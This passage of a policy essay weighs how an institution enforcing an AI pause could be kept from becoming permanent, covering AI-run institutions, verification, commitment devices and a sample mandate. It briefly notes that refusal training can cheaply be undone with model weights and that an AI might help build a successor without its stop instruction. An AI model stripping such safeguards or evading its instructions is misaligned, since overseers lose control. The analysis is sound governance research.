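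But MacAskill's imaginary world government also becomes permanent through a schedule of doubling terms. One commenter on his post objected that a convention extended first by a month and then by a year could itself slide gradually into lock-in. Another worried that people who want fast progress would see a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one, which would make it harder to win support for even the first month.

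The best answer to the first objection is to put the pause and its guardian on separate schedules. Governments could renew the limits on AI for longer periods as they became more confident that the limits were needed. The guardian's terms would stay short, and new people would take over. Each term would also need a task, since Congress reviewed nothing in its brief extensions of Section 702 and Nepal's assembly wasted much of its extra time.

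### AI systems with an instruction to stop

A more ambitious hope is to give the job to machines that have no careers to protect. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any goal "until the values in question imply that they should stop". Closing on a certain date could be one such goal.

They describe several ways to keep the goal from changing. The institution could store exact copies of its original AI systems and correct any errors in the stored data. When a hard case arose, it could start a fresh copy, explain the situation and ask what to do. It could also brief several copies in different ways and let them discuss the answer or vote, so that a random change in one would not decide the matter. Rival governments could design such a system together and let it enforce their compromise.

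Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution could preserve information and defend itself, but less sure that people could give AI the right goal or prevent every kind of drift. An instruction to stop on a set date is a very simple goal, so it should be easier to preserve than a whole moral outlook. An instruction to stop when the world is safe requires much more judgement. A very cautious institution might also protect its goals by blocking any reasoning that could change them, which would suppress the reflection that the pause was meant to allow and, in the extreme, halt progress in philosophy.

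Whoever writes the instruction could write "obey me" instead. Other governments would need to check that the guardian's AI really had the agreed goal and that nobody had a second, hidden system. Patell and Guest consider both very hard to verify. Anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. An AI that obeyed the instruction might also help to build a successor that lacked it. Developers could try to make each system pass the instruction on, but the same technique could make a bad principle permanent.

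AI could therefore make a promise more reliable after several governments had agreed on it and checked it. The governments would still need to trust one another while they wrote the instruction, or have enough power to insist on inspections.

### What a dominant power can promise

Patell and Guest study a similar commitment. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it an overwhelming advantage. They want to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely.

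The United States would face two special difficulties in making a credible promise to stand down. A penalty that looks severe today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. Its intentions could also change, because new leaders take over and power may change the existing ones. In the simplest model, as with any credible commitment, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain. Spending money in advance to show good faith does not help, because an aggressive state would also pay to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable.

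A deposit works better in principle, since the state loses it only by breaking the promise. But if the state gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it need only keep its promise until then. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American AI chips in a country outside US control. Americans could use the chips remotely for as long as they liked, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

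They also discuss systems that would automatically disable important American assets after a first strike, and cite the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran as a precedent. The dispute over that procedure suggests that an automatic penalty also needs a trigger that both sides accept.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure whether the United States will gain such power or would misuse it. They are also more hopeful when rivals expect to catch up, because the promise would then need to hold for only a few years. Neither reason applies well to a guardian. If it could stop all dangerous AI work, its power would not be in doubt, and no one else would be allowed to catch up during the pause.

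O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* draws on contract law. Parties who cannot predict what advanced AI will do can agree now to accept a later decision, made under standards they set in advance. They might let an expert make that decision and treat it as binding, as companies do in disputes over an asset's value. This would suit a guardian's founders, who could not define "safe" precisely at the start.

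A promise to renegotiate is much weaker. In a dispute between Kuwait and the oil company Aminoil, a tribunal held that "an obligation to negotiate is not an obligation to agree". A party that has grown stronger since signing can simply refuse new terms. O'Keefe's remedy is a default that leaves the stronger party much worse off if talks fail. The promise also has to set specific standards. An American court refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their "best efforts" to agree on a renewal, because there was no standard for measuring those efforts. A guardian's promise to use its best efforts to finish would have the same defect.

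Contract law relies on courts to enforce it, and no court could compel a guardian with the world's strongest forces. The founders would therefore have to hold the deposit themselves, in a form the guardian could not easily take back.

### Staying too long or leaving too early

A guardian of the pause could permanently end self-government if it stays too long, but leaving too early could let someone build an AI that nobody can control. How cautious to be about renewing it depends on whether it becomes less likely to stand down over time.

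If the chance of ending halves at each renewal date, the risk of a permanent guardian rises from 39 per cent at the outset to 65 per cent after it survives the first date and 90 per cent after it survives the third. The first renewal raises this risk the most. If the chance of ending stays constant, a renewal does little more than add another term.

Suppose a permanent guardian would be as bad as an AI disaster, and renewal would eliminate the risk of disaster. With the halving chance, the first renewal is worthwhile only if closing the guardian has more than a 65 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Someone who thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as a permanent guardian should renew if that chance is above 6.5 per cent. People who agree on all the evidence could therefore still disagree about renewal.

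Either mistake may be reversible for a while. A comment on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* argues that a deal against all AI progress would not last for millennia, and that the world would have to choose a course again after it dissolved. Governments could start another pause if nobody had built anything dangerous in the meantime. They could also remove a guardian that overstayed, as long as they had kept their own forces. A good mandate should protect both options by having the guardian close by default and keeping the limits on AI in force for a short time afterward.

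### A sample mandate

No mandate would bind a guardian that had sole control of soldiers and chips. The mandate below therefore assumes a treaty among at least a dozen states, none of which could defeat the rest combined. The mandate's numbers are illustrative.

1. *The guardian may inspect computing sites and stop banned work on AI. It may not pass other laws, borrow money or charge fees. Members approve its budget each year.* Chile's Convention, which could only draft, left on time, while the assemblies in Nepal and Venezuela that also made laws extended their terms. The budget rule has weaker support, because Congress has kept funding hundreds of programmes after their authorisations expired.

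2. *Members keep all armed forces. No member hosts more than a quarter of the guardian's computers, and each host may shut down those on its territory if the guardian stays past its term.* Intelsat supports this clause, since its smaller members had leverage of this kind over the United States. Russia's constituent assembly is a warning, because a body without soldiers could not survive its first day against people who had them.

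3. *The mandate ends after five years unless three quarters of the members vote to renew it. They may renew it twice.* New START's single extension was also its last, because neither government could lift the cap alone. Nepal undermines the clause, since its assembly had a similar cap and voted to remove it.

4. *Changing these rules takes the consent of every member, and no member may give the guardian similar powers under another law or treaty.* South Africa's interim constitution supports the first half, because no majority could cancel its guarantee of power-sharing early. American export controls show why the second half is necessary. They also show its limits, as a government that declares an emergency can usually find a law to justify it.

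5. *All the guardian's orders end with its mandate. Control of chip licences for ordinary uses passes to the members' own regulators, who hold shares of the key from the start.* South Africa's constitution applies the same time limit to an emergency and to orders made under it. Section 702 shows what happens otherwise, since surveillance continued under approvals that outlived the law. The transfer of licences matters because, as with Ethereum's difficulty bomb, people will postpone an expiry that would shut down services they need.

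6. *A separate panel inspects the guardian's work and publishes a yearly estimate of the remaining danger. A late report does not extend the mandate.* Audits that Congress ordered in 2006 exposed misuse of the FBI's powers, which supports an outside review. Australia's control orders undermine the clause, because parliament extended them after its own independent monitor had recommended repeal.

7. *Members of the guardian serve one term and return to guaranteed jobs. They may not work for a successor body for three years, and they have no immunity for breaking this mandate.* The Resolution Trust Corporation closed on time with jobs waiting for many of its staff. France's experience in 1791 counts against the bar on later work, since the new legislature had to start without its most experienced people.

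8. *When the mandate ends, the basic limits on AI continue for two years under the members' own laws. Keeping them longer takes a new vote.* The UN force in Lebanon, which is due to close with no agreed successor, shows the need for an interim arrangement. France's emergency powers undermine the two-year limit, because parliament moved them into ordinary law with an end date and later made them permanent. If that happened to the limits on AI, the pause could last too long, but no single body would control it.
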